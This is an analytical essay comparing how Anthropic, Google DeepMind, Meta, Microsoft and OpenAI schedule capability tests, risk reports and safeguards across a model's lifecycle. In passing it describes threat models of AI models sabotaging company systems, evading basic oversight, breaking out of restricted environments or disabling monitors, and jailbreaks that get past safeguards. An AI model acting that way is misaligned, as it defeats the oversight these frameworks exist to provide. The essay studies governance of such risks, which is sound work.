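| What makes an assessment due? | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; a much more capable public model; a much riskier internal model |
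| What may not proceed until a stated condition is met? | Training, storage and use of a model above a threshold | Work on highly capable models, in two situations that depend on competitors |
| What must the company repeat? | Capability tests, and a yearly re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards | Risk Reports |
| When does the duty end? | When the company no longer holds the weights | When neither the public nor staff are using the model |

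Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each Risk Report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that it could write more thorough reports without incorporating last-minute changes. New releases don't require a new Risk Report, though Anthropic publishes a system card for each one.

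A Risk Report must cover every model that is publicly available on the coverage date and every internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must cover any other internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier Risk Report. Only two kinds of risk count for this purpose: misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access to a company's systems might sabotage them, and automated research and development (R&D), where AI speeds up research to a destabilising degree.

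Version 3.0 also counted chemical and biological weapons risks for internal models. Leaving them out makes some sense if only employees use the models, but someone who stole the weights could still use a model to help build a weapon.

The report must present the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The policy sets no condition that a model must meet, so their approval is not a gate in the sense used earlier.

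In each report, Anthropic must look back at the riskier models it has deployed internally since the previous report and consider whether the decisions to deploy them still seem reasonable. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review process that the company uses before internal deployment, though the policy doesn't require one.

No requirement in version 3.4 falls due during a training run. The end of the lifecycle has also become less clear. Version 2.2 set conditions for storing a model, so they applied for as long as the weights existed. Version 3.4 does not require analysis of a model that nobody is using on the coverage date, even if its weights are still stored. Anthropic has made separate commitments on retired models.

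### Analyses between reports

In two cases, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next Risk Report. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy gives no grace period, so the analysis is due at release.

The second trigger concerns models in internal use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish once it determines that one of these models could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated R&D risks than any model it has publicly analysed. For both triggers, the earlier analysis may have appeared in a system card, so each new card can raise the threshold for the next model.

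Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 June with a coverage date of 2 May. Staff started using a new model on 10 May, so the report need not cover it. On 15 June, Anthropic determines that the model has crossed the threshold for internal models.

- **By 15 July**, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks.
- **Between 1 September and 1 December**, it must publish the next Risk Report. That report must cover the model if staff are still using it on the new coverage date, and it must review the decision to let them.

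Staff may keep using the model throughout, so it may have been in use for 66 days by the time outsiders can read the first analysis. If Anthropic released the model to the public on 1 July, the first trigger would also apply and the analysis would be due that day.

The weak point is that the policy sets no deadline for the determination made on 15 June. If Anthropic had reached the same view in August, the analysis would have been due in September. If it had never reached that view, and the model wasn't doing large-scale autonomous research, no analysis would have been due while the model stayed internal.

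Anthropic gave staff access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect with a similar 30-day rule. If Anthropic had made its determination that day, an analysis would have been due by 26 March, twelve days before it announced the model. These dates don't show a breach, since the 30 days run from the determination, not first use. The policy also doesn't define "publicly deploy", so it is unclear which of the two triggers would cover a release to selected partners only.

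### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining commitments to delay development are in Appendix A of version 3.4, and they depend on what competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

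In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, the appendix commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to a delay.

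Neither commitment to delay applies in what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, because Anthropic would have no lead and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but this is a statement of intent with no specified conditions.

### METR's criticism of the August 2026 report

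Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the main changes. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that one of its automated misuse filters had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. METR's later review refers to the "July 15th models", which suggests that the report covers models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication and the longest interval the policy allows.

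METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) had already found that this section of the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR's criticism of the second report was narrower but more awkward for Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

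That threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

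The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR separately assessed Anthropic's progress up to October and estimated its pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR also attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. Given that range, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2, and the public report gave little indication of how close it was to that figure.

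Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The terms for outside reviewers have varied as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. That review came out in October. The review of automated R&D came out 83 days after the report, nearly halfway to the deadline for the next report.

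### The statement of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. An earlier amendment had said that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the new amendment, the company said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the new amendment, stated that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about that.

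Both statements can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It can have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or it can observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If effective compute would otherwise grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, for about 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Because a forecast is enough for this second test, a company can meet it before any single model does.

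The same threshold also determines when external review becomes compulsory. At least one external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. However, the 10 November statement was about the company's rate of progress, and the policy defines "highly capable" model by model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could argue that no current model qualifies and that external review is still optional.

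The external review requirement is better read as applying now. The policy describes the threshold as reflecting the definition of highly capable models, and its summary lists external review among the steps Anthropic will take at that threshold. The other condition, significant redaction, depends on whether readers of the public version could meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance) can decide that they couldn't. Given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, the next report could easily meet this condition.

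If a review is compulsory, Anthropic must give the reviewer an almost complete version of the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice. The Trust can also request a review when none is compulsory. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

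None of this stops development, and Anthropic can publish the report or deploy a model without waiting for the reviewer's comments. The next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027, must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the safeguards it recommends for the industry at that point. These safeguards include protection against theft by the most capable states and against malicious employees with the highest level of access. If Anthropic falls short, it has to say so, but it only has to delay in the situations described in Appendix A.

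### The case for the redesign and the case against it

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous, or which safeguards it will need. Fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

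Critics object that Anthropic gave up its binding gates. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's proposals for such policies, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Under version 3.4, the company could rate its own models as highly dangerous in a published report and still continue, as long as it explains why the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This approval, which applies to the report rather than to a model, is the closest thing to a general gate in the current text.

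The old gates were weaker than they looked because Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, and it eventually rewrote the policy. A strict gate also gives a company a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. In August 2026, crossing the threshold would mainly have meant more outside review, and even so the public report was more confident than the private one. The temptation would presumably have been greater if crossing it had meant a pause. The Risk Reports also gave METR a detailed argument to examine about Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models.

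But the rewrite also shifted the burden of proof, which is harder to defend. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only when Anthropic determines that it is. In August, the company privately thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of 2. The old rule would have treated that much doubt as crossing the threshold, but under the new one Anthropic could report that it had not yet reached it.

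## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each revised their frameworks between February and April 2026, and those versions were still current late in the year. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, no longer uses fixed increases in computing power to trigger testing. Its main assessment now comes before a model's first release outside the company. Meta's duties begin earlier, while the model is still being planned. Of the three, only Microsoft names a test during pretraining.

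### Early-warning tests at Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, is the latest version the company lists. It centres on critical capability levels, which describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. There are five levels, one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, when its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but less than severe.

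Google runs early-warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a critical level. These test for the abilities that Google's threat scenarios depend on. Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may only change the alert threshold.

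Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used to include a schedule for these tests. In version 1.0, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic, Google planned a safety margin, which was to be at least as long as the gap between tests.

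Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for the safety margin or the gap between tests, so outsiders can't check whether the margin covers the gap. Google may test more often if fast progress shrinks the margin. A full assessment is due before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. When Google finishes a post-training run on a later version, it compares that version with the last one it fully assessed. It must repeat the full assessment before release only if capabilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

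Google counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Extended post-training could therefore produce a far more capable system that still counts as the same model. This matters less than it might because the need for a new assessment depends on how much the capabilities have changed. IEC 61508 has a similar rule for modifications.

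The rule is weaker when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. If outsiders built much better tools around a year-old Gemini model, Google might notice through its monitoring, but the rule would not require a new test.

### When Google needs a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google needs one when a model has reached a critical level, but a simpler assessment of the remaining risk is enough for a tracked level. In either case, Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google puts the model to the uses shown here.

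| Level the model has reached | Before external deployment | Before internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked level for weapons | Risk assessment | No review |
| Critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Risk assessment and safety case | No review |
| Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Risk assessment | Risk assessment, for high-risk uses |
| Critical level for AI research | Risk assessment and safety case | Risk assessment and safety case, for high-risk uses |

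Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) extended the requirement for safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models that had reached a critical level in AI research. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Ten engineers using a model for security work would now count as high-risk deployment, but thousands of employees using it to summarise documents probably would not. The new criterion reflects risk better than the number of users does, although Google decides which uses qualify.

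There is no review before internal use for the misuse levels because Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against dishonest employees.

The internal review applies to models that have reached a capability level, but the only fixed deadline for fully assessing a new model is its external deployment. Staff could be using the model to automate research weeks before then. Google says it carries out its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, so it can test earlier but doesn't have to.

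One of the research levels can't serve as a warning before a model's first use, because a model reaches it only after Google has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. The tracked level for stealth partly fills this gap, because it depends on what a model can do. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk internal uses.

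Training can continue after a model reaches a capability level if Google considers the security of the weights adequate. For the misuse levels, Google recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with stricter protection for the research levels. But it may accept weaker protection if other companies protect similar models no better. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or add other precautions, if a model's capabilities advanced before its safeguards were ready, but version 3.1 contains no such statement.

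In the outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, since the governance section is a single paragraph and names no one who can refuse a release.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and announced a limited release. Under version 3.1, Google can skip the full assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment if it would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached one of the levels. The glossary defines such deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, however capable the model, so Argon's restricted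 release might qualify. Google nonetheless assessed Argon against its critical and tracked levels and published the results in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October. The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work.

Google's framework implies a lifecycle that begins with a largely undivided development stage. The later stages are high-risk internal use, pre-release assessment, external deployment and monitoring. Google then repeatedly post-trains new versions and checks them. If Google already knows that a new model has reached a relevant level, the first fixed checkpoint is the review before high-risk internal use. Otherwise, it is the assessment before external deployment.

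Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind would reassess new versions of a model until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 drops this end point, which means at least that deploying a successor no longer ends the duty to reassess an older model still in use. The last assessment with a fixed time is now the check on the final version that Google releases. The periodic assessments for stealthy models have no stated end.

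### Meta's process from plan to decision

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026. The company announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. The model was therefore already finished when outsiders saw the new rules.

Meta divides its process into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. In the first, staff set out what they expect a planned model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need, and how they intend to release it. They choose a reference class of comparable models and track the new one against it during development. Meta also holds periodic workshops with experts to work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe through cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or a loss of human control. This resembles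 the early phases of IEC 61508, because Meta identifies the hazards before it designs tests for them. Neither Google nor Microsoft requires such a forecast for each model.

During evaluation, good results on simple tests trigger harder ones. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with self-contained hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, the model counts as moderate risk or lower. The bar is lower than it looks, because one success in ten is enough. A model that solved a puzzle in only 13% of independent attempts would still pass about 75% of the time:

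1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Meta provisionally classes a model as high-risk if it reaches 75% in any category, and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has run more realistic tests, such as breaking into a network of several defended machines. Meta usually tests a version without safety measures to find the most the model could do.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign one of three risk levels:

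- At moderate or lower risk, the model could not contribute substantially to any of the threat scenarios. Meta may deploy it.
- At high risk, deployment could contribute substantially to one of them. Meta may deploy the model only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
- At critical risk, continued development could itself contribute substantially to a scenario. A model is also critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned setting. Meta may continue development only once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.

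Meta's previous framework labelled critical risk "Stop" and high risk "Do not release". The new version labels them "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", dropping the presumption that dangerous work stops first and resumes later. Under both versions, development stops if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The new version also lowers the main test for high risk, from uniquely enabling a scenario to contributing substantially to it, so more models should need safeguards.

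In the final stage, Meta assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. One of the same two executives can approve deployment, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. The other steps Meta must take depend on who will get the model.

| Type of deployment | Who gets the model | Specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Meta's staff | Regular assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
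| Limited | Vetted outside parties | None |
| Controlled | A small share of product users | Preliminary assessment beforehand, if the model is probably more capable than earlier ones |
| Closed release | Users of Meta's products | Preparedness report |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Preparedness report, and tests with further training |

A preparedness report explains the risks, the test results and the reasons for the decision. Meta must publish it "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so it could come out after the release.

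Meta's framework doesn't make clear whether executives must also approve internal use. Its definition of deployment includes use by Meta's own staff, which suggests that they must. But Meta adds that some requirements don't apply to every type of deployment, and it specifies only some of the exceptions. The critical level gives some protection either way, since it covers dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights.

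Small modifications inherit the risk level of the original model. A new report is due when an update uses substantially more computing power, crosses a risk level, or materially increases dangerous capabilities, for instance through new tools. Meta must also update a report promptly after a major incident or if it opens the weights of a previously closed model.

Meta's stages are, in order, planning and threat modelling, training with continuous tracking, evaluation, safeguards, an approval decision, deployment in one of five forms, and updates. The first duty applies when Meta outlines a planned model, but the framework sets no end point for the duties. Safeguards for a model above the risk thresholds must last "throughout the model lifecycle", and Meta doesn't say when that lifecycle ends.

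### What open weights do to the later stages

A company can correct some of its mistakes after releasing a closed model. Suppose users find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, and use it to obtain instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The company can search its records for other people who have used the jailbreak, close their accounts, add a filter and retrain the model. If none of that works, it can take the model offline.

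If the company has published the weights, it can do very little of this. It can't see conversations that take place on other people's computers. It can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old copies or make anyone switch, and people who want the dangerous capability have a reason to keep the old version. Others can modify the model without any assessment. The stages of operation, modification and retirement still happen, but largely outside the company's control.

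The decision to release must therefore also address the risks that those later stages would otherwise handle. For a closed release, Meta considers what an attacker could achieve through its servers. For an open release, it also considers attackers who train the model further, and Meta itself trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

Some safeguards provide almost no justification for releasing a model's weights. One of Meta's example criteria for biological risk is that a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under every attack in a typical collection. Meeting these thresholds is useful evidence of safety when Meta controls the model. But as Google DeepMind pointed out in 2024, releasing the weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into a model.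 A model that is high risk without its refusals is therefore probably still high risk once its weights are released. The developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the capability earlier, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

Further training also can't reveal everything, because Meta prepares models for testing with the tools available at the time, and people may use copies of a released model for years with better tools. A repeat test two years after release could show that the model had become dangerous, but by then the developer could only warn others and be more careful with its next release. A wide safety margin at release would help, but Meta's framework doesn't set one for open models.

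Meta argues that releasing models openly lets outsiders inspect them, which should improve trust and the science of testing. Independent researchers do gain a kind of access that closed models rarely allow. Their findings can improve the next model's safeguards, but they can't repair the copies already in circulation.

A company can reduce the problem by running a model as a closed service first. Part of the operating stage then comes before the irreversible decision to release the model openly, so the company has evidence from real use when it decides. Meta's rule on updating reports when a closed model becomes open fits this approach, but its framework doesn't require a closed period.

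Google's framework has an exception for open release. Once a model reaches a capability level, further development or deployment normally requires adequate security for the weights. Google DeepMind can also meet this condition by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Open release requires some exception, because published weights can't be protected from theft. But this exception lets a single judgement about benefits replace a safeguard that would otherwise last as long as the model.

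### Microsoft's screening and deeper assessment

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) uses a light test, called a leading indicator assessment, to decide when a more resource-intensive one is necessary. The assessment consists of benchmarks similar to public ones for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning and tool use. Microsoft treats these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as early signs of dangerous ones, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

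Microsoft runs this screening during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The check after post-training is new; Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) did not include one between the end of pretraining and the pre-deployment check.

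The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework covered models that the company expected to have frontier capabilities, and any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The current version covers whatever counts as a frontier model under the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws. For the EU, this lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Microsoft must also screen models that it fine-tunes, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Lighter fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, but does not trigger a screening under this rule.

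A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. In 2025, Microsoft defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one ability, or better than frontier performance in most abilities. Under that definition, a model that only matched its rivals could have avoided the deeper assessment, even if those rivals were already dangerous. The 2026 version uses the phrase without defining it, so outsiders cannot tell which screening results trigger the deeper assessment.

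Microsoft also replaces benchmarks as they become too easy. The best models should typically score below 70% on any it uses. This keeps the screening sensitive to progress, but successive rounds may use different tests, making one model's progress harder to track.

For the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. For example, a model is rated high if it gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known biological weapon. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards, and senior executives can approve deployment only after the rating falls to medium or low. The framework also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation,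 but Microsoft is still working out what level of risk to accept for them, and neither yet has a threshold that could delay a release.

If Microsoft can't reduce a risk sufficiently, it must pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. Since the first screening takes place during pretraining, the pause could in principle interrupt a training run. But Microsoft doesn't specify when in the run that screening must happen, so a test near the end would satisfy the rule.

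Microsoft's framework used to require the deeper assessment again at least every six months. It now requires a repeat only after a material change in the deployed model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning or giving customers the ability to fine-tune the model. According to the change log, the new timing follows emerging industry standards. It also saves effort, because a full assessment of an unchanged model may find nothing new. But the six-monthly check now measures only general abilities. For example, users might find a way to make a released model much better at discovering software flaws, and the next screening might show higher scores in software engineering. The 2025 rule would have required a new test of the model's hacking ability within six months of the last one, while the 2026 rule requires one only if Microsoft decides that the users' discovery has materially changed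 the risk.

Microsoft's framework, like Meta's, leaves some doubt about internal use. It requires a decision before "deployment" but doesn't define the word, so staff might be able to use a model before executives approve it. The framework is part of a wider programme that follows the four functions of the NIST AI RMF. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central review before release as an addition to those functions. NIST leaves fixed checkpoints of this kind to each organisation.

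Microsoft's framework therefore implies a lifecycle that begins with pretraining, with one screening during it and another at the end. Post-training and a third screening come next, followed by deeper assessment and safeguards where necessary. The model then needs a final screening and executive approval before deployment, and is screened every six months afterwards. The first duty applies during pretraining, when the model must also have baseline security. The framework gives no date or event that ends the six-monthly screening and has no provision for retirement. Read literally, it requires screening for as long as the model remains in scope, even if nobody is using it.

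## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, contains the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in the European Union and California. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the new document as an application of the relevant parts of it. But the Frontier Governance Framework contains more about what happens after a release, and only the Preparedness Framework expressly requires OpenAI to halt development.

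Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, was still the latest version in early December 2026, although OpenAI had announced a revision in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

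Each category has two thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one with Critical capability creates a danger with no ready precedent. These are the specific requirements for a High model:

| Category | What a High model could do | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before external release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls | None | Safeguards against misuse |
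| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | None | None |

Training can continue after a model reaches the High level, as long as the security controls are in place. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must then keep the risk sufficiently low during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

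OpenAI gives two alternative signs that a model is Critical for self-improvement. One is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The other is several months in which generational improvements, like the one from o1 to o3, take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 (about 4 weeks instead of 20). If OpenAI relied on the second sign, it would halt development only after months of very fast progress.

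Version 2 does not specify the Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity, while version 2 was still in force.

### Two reports and an advisory group

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have High or Critical capability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do.

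The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by human experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

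A model needs approval before release, and the final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can also decide without it. A board committee has oversight, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

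### How the trigger points changed

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included a test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a much shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold or Google's sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 35-fold in a year, as Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, it doubles about five times:

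log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1

Fourfold increases would come about two and a half times a year, and sixfold increases about twice.

The 2023 version also required a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical for each risk, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

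Version 2 has neither the doubling rule nor the monthly report. OpenAI now tests a model during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release, and it chooses which version to test. This rule depends on forecasts, but Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new text hardly mentions forecasting.

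OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, which was a reason to move away from compute-based intervals. But it could have kept another kind of fixed interval, as Microsoft did with its six-monthly screening.

One clear improvement is that OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. In 2023, it planned to judge safeguards by repeating the capability tests with them in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses dangerous questions does badly on such tests, even if a simple jailbreak would make it answer.

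Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets no interval for repeating tests after a model's release. It requires a new assessment if OpenAI changes the terms of deployment so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Small updates are covered if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. OpenAI would have to test an update to discover such a gain, but the framework doesn't require it to test every update.

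### Which risks bring internal use into scope

OpenAI counts an AI agent used only by its own staff as a covered deployment if the agent substantially advances the frontier of capability. Such an agent needs a Capabilities Report before staff start using it. This checkpoint is earlier than Google's, which normally comes before external release.

Only High cybersecurity capability leads to a specific safeguard for internal use. The concern is that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might break out of its restricted environment or disable the systems that monitor it. Before "large-scale" internal deployment, a term the framework doesn't define, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment. It could show, for instance, that the model can't carry out such tasks alone, that monitors reliably catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would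 need.

The self-improvement category has no such requirement, which is odd because the danger there comes mainly from use inside the company. A High model in this category would do the work of many research engineers and have access to its successors' code, yet OpenAI specifies only security controls. Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted misalignment safeguards here too.

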